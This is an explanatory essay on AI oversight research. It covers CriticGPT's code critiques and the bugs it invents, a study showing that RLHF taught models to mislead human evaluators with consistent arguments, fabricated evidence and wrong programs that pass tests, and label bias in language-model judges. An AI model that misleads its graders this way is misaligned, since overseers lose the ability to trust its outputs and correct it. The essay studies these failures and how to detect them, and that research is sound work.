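In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied a harder task, reviewing Python code written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF to train a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, on contractors' ratings of critiques. Because a contractor who can't find a bug can't tell whether a critique has found it, the contractors first inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them. They also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

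The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals. In a third condition, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Reviewers often deleted some of these but added their own less often. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

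CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because reviewers made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know particular Python libraries. For naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the reviewers' 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by reviewers using CriticGPT to those by unaided reviewers 60% of the time.

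CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues plot the rates of invented problems in a bar chart without giving the percentages, so only their order is certain:

| Who wrote the critique | Invented problems | Coverage of real problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | Fewest | Lowest |
| Reviewer with CriticGPT | More than a reviewer alone, fewer than CriticGPT alone | About the same as CriticGPT alone |
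| CriticGPT alone | Fewer than ChatGPT | Much higher than a reviewer alone |
| ChatGPT alone | Most | Lower than CriticGPT |

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" describes CriticGPT's rate as "still quite high". The ratings behind this order are less reliable than those for caught bugs. Contractors agreed well on whether a critique mentioned a bug that had been described to them, but less well on the critique's other qualities.

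One printed critique raises both a serious problem and a minor one, which a grader has to tell apart. A user wanted a function that opens files only in the directory "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged this as insecure because a directory with a similar name would pass the check. A grader can confirm this with a single example, such as "/safedir-old". CriticGPT also flagged that the function could only read files, though the user hadn't asked for it to write them. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstated such issues. A grader who only counted the comments would think the code was worse than it is.

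### Finding more and inventing more

A critic that makes more comments is more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining CriticGPT. For each program they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n,$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how much extra comments count. Across the four settings they tried, the average critique had between two and five comments.

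To see why the two rates rise together, suppose that each comment has a 20% chance of identifying the real bug and a 15% chance of being invented, independently of the others. These figures are invented too. The chances for a whole critique of *k* comments are 1 − 0.8ᵏ and 1 − 0.85ᵏ:

| | Catches the bug | Contains an invented problem |
|---|---|---|
| Two comments | 36% | 28% |
| Five comments | 67% | 56% |
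| Five comments, after a reviewer has edited them | 63% | 27% |

In the last row, the reviewer deletes 60% of invented comments and 10% of correct ones. The edited critique contains about as many invented problems as the two-comment critique but catches far more bugs. McAleese and colleagues found a similar advantage for people working with CriticGPT, who achieved a better balance between bugs caught and problems invented than the model did alone at any setting. The reviewers must therefore have been able to tell invented comments from real ones to some extent, because deleting comments at random would only have made the critiques shorter.

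The best balance between catching real bugs and reporting false ones depends on how the critique is used. A programmer who reads a false bug report loses a few minutes, but a grader who believes it may mark down a correct answer, and that grade then becomes training data. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would produce the best model, because finding out would require collecting data and training a model separately for each setting. All the code in their main tests contained a known bug, so the tests don't measure how often CriticGPT invents problems in sound code.

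### From better critiques to better grades

A more complete critique is useful for training only if it leads to a more accurate grade. McAleese and colleagues looked for evidence of this in ChatGPT's training data by having CriticGPT review answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

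The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reading the critique. The 24% seems to cover only answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all the answers, and those included every faulty one, 24% of the flagged answers would be 6% of the total. CriticGPT would then have been useful for choosing which answers to check again, but its critiques would not have helped reviewers find more faults. Some reviewers may also have accepted problems that weren't real. A fairer test would have other annotators re-rate the same flagged answers without the critique.

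McAleese and colleagues tested grading accuracy directly by giving contractors two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one of which passed all the tests, and 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions didn't significantly improve their choices. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems, whereas the critic got one attempt per solution and couldn't find the remaining bugs. The test used an early critic, so a stronger one might do better. But the result is what we would expect from the exam problems, where a model that can't find the actual mistake can only suggest possible ones.

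In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), its announcement of CriticGPT, OpenAI also acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems in critiques, but it doesn't say how often.

### Training on graders' approval

Graders' mistakes become more serious when a model learns to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how people judged the same models' answers before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study.

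The evaluators were 35 freelancers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and 10 students, who had 10 minutes per program and could run it. RLHF barely improved the share of correct answers, but people approved many more of the wrong ones:

| | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Change in approval of all answers | Change in evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
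| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points | +15.6 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points | +7.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points | +14.4 points |

The last two columns also show roughly what happened to correct answers. Approval counts the right answers that people accept plus the wrong ones they accept, while errors are the right answers they reject plus the wrong ones they accept. If the share of right answers, *m*, stays the same, the change in their acceptance rate, Δ*H*, satisfies

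$$m\,\Delta H = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta\text{approval} - \Delta\text{errors}).$$

For programs, this is very close to zero, so nearly all of the increase in approval came from wrong programs. For questions, it is +1.0 point with the general reward and −4.8 points with the task-specific reward. Unlike rationale A in the first section, RLHF made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

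Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more convincing. Training had thus removed some of the contradictions that readers without other knowledge rely on to spot errors. The trained model's incorrect programs often passed every test that evaluators wrote. Evaluators used the full three minutes per question and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they weren't being lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model improved at the task and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

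The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may be different for current models or careful graders. Later evidence is mostly indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models were more persuasive than expert debaters, but they compared models with people, not the same model before and after training. Wen and colleagues also point out that most methods for helping graders, unlike that of Saunders and colleagues, have not been tested on errors that mislead in this way.

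### Model judges that explain their verdicts

Developers also replace human graders with language-model judges, which give a verdict and reasons that a person can audit. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether such verdicts depend on the texts being compared. They had five small open models compare pairs of summaries, changed only an irrelevant label on each summary, and checked whether the verdict and the reasons changed.

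In the main comparison, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. When two people checked 100 pairs, they called 94 and 92 of them ties. The labels, however, presented the first summary as the work of a language model and the second as the output of an older program that extracts sentences. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred the first summary, without labels and then with them:

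| Judge | Direct verdict | Verdict by criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

When Gemma gave a direct verdict and a short explanation, it chose each summary almost equally often without labels, but always chose the first summary with them. Adding labels to the same texts therefore reversed 460 of its 1,000 verdicts.

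It is less clear whether the judges responded to the content of the labels. When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels, a judge that followed them should have switched to the second summary, but with direct verdicts all five still chose the first at least 750 times. In the main text, the researchers describe this as almost no movement towards the false label, but in the appendix they describe it as strong anchoring to that label. Badges with no useful information also changed the verdicts, mostly in favour of the first summary, although Qwen chose the second 770 times. The safest conclusion is that irrelevant labels can decide a close comparison. When the two summaries were identical, the judges called a tie at least 976 times out of 1,000 despite the labels.

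The evidence that the judges' reasons changed with the labels is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues used embeddings to compare explanations written with and without labels in cases where the verdict stayed the same. They report a difference of about 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their reasons. But by the paper's formula, a difference of 0.78 would mean that the two embeddings pointed in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, and some of those changes could be harmless rewording.

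Another measure was how often an explanation's wording was closer to a description of the label it was supposed to favour than to a description of the other label. This was about 43% for Mistral, the highest of the five models, and no more than about 10% for three of the others. We can't tell whether the labels changed the wording, because we don't have the corresponding figures for explanations written without labels.

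### Two ways to make a judge resist the labels

The last two columns of the table show the defences that Tapwal and colleagues tried. In the first, the judge had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This led to many ties when there were no labels, which was appropriate for such similar summaries, but most of the ties disappeared once the labels were visible. The labels shifted more verdicts than they did without the criteria, even though a rationale organised by criteria may look easier to audit.

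In the second defence, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts. It then scored the summaries using only these notes, which it could not change, and ranked the summaries by score. Labels hardly affected the resulting verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues also tested padding one summary with redundant text or giving it a more confident tone. These changes moved at most 2% of verdicts towards the altered summary, compared with 4–11% for direct verdicts and 8–14% for verdicts by criteria.

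However, a judge that takes evidence first answers "tie" in 82–94% of the unlabelled comparisons. That was right for these pairs, but a judge that always answered "tie" would also be unaffected by every cue, and it would be useless. Tapwal and colleagues don't show that this method still finds the better summary when there is one. The simplest defence against a label is to remove it before the judge sees the texts, but this doesn't work for length or tone, which are part of the summary.

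### Auditing a judge by its reasons

Suppose Gemma picks the first summary and explains that it covers the main points accurately and reads well. An auditor can check this against the source document and find it true. But it is equally true of the second summary, so Gemma could have given the same reasons for the opposite verdict. As with the page title in the first section's drug example, the label may have determined the verdict, rather than the reasons the auditor is reading.

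An auditor can do better by comparing the two summaries without labels and recording a preference before reading the judge's verdict. This would show that the pair is close to a tie, so the confident verdict must have some other explanation. Rerunning the judge on a few hundred pairs with the labels removed would show how many of its verdicts depend on them. Requiring the judge to name a specific difference between the texts could also help, because the auditor could check both texts for it. Quotations helped fact-checkers in a similar way.

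Few experiments seem to have put people in the auditor's role. Tapwal and colleagues had people check how similar the summaries were, but didn't test whether they could detect a verdict that depended on a label, and they leave human validation of the explanations to future work. Saunders and McAleese studied people who read critiques of an answer, which is a different task from checking a judge's choice between two answers. A suitable experiment would mix pairs of texts that the judge had ranked correctly with pairs where a false label had led it to choose the text that experts agreed was worse. Some auditors would see only the verdict, others would see the verdict with its reasons, and the rest would judge the texts themselves first.
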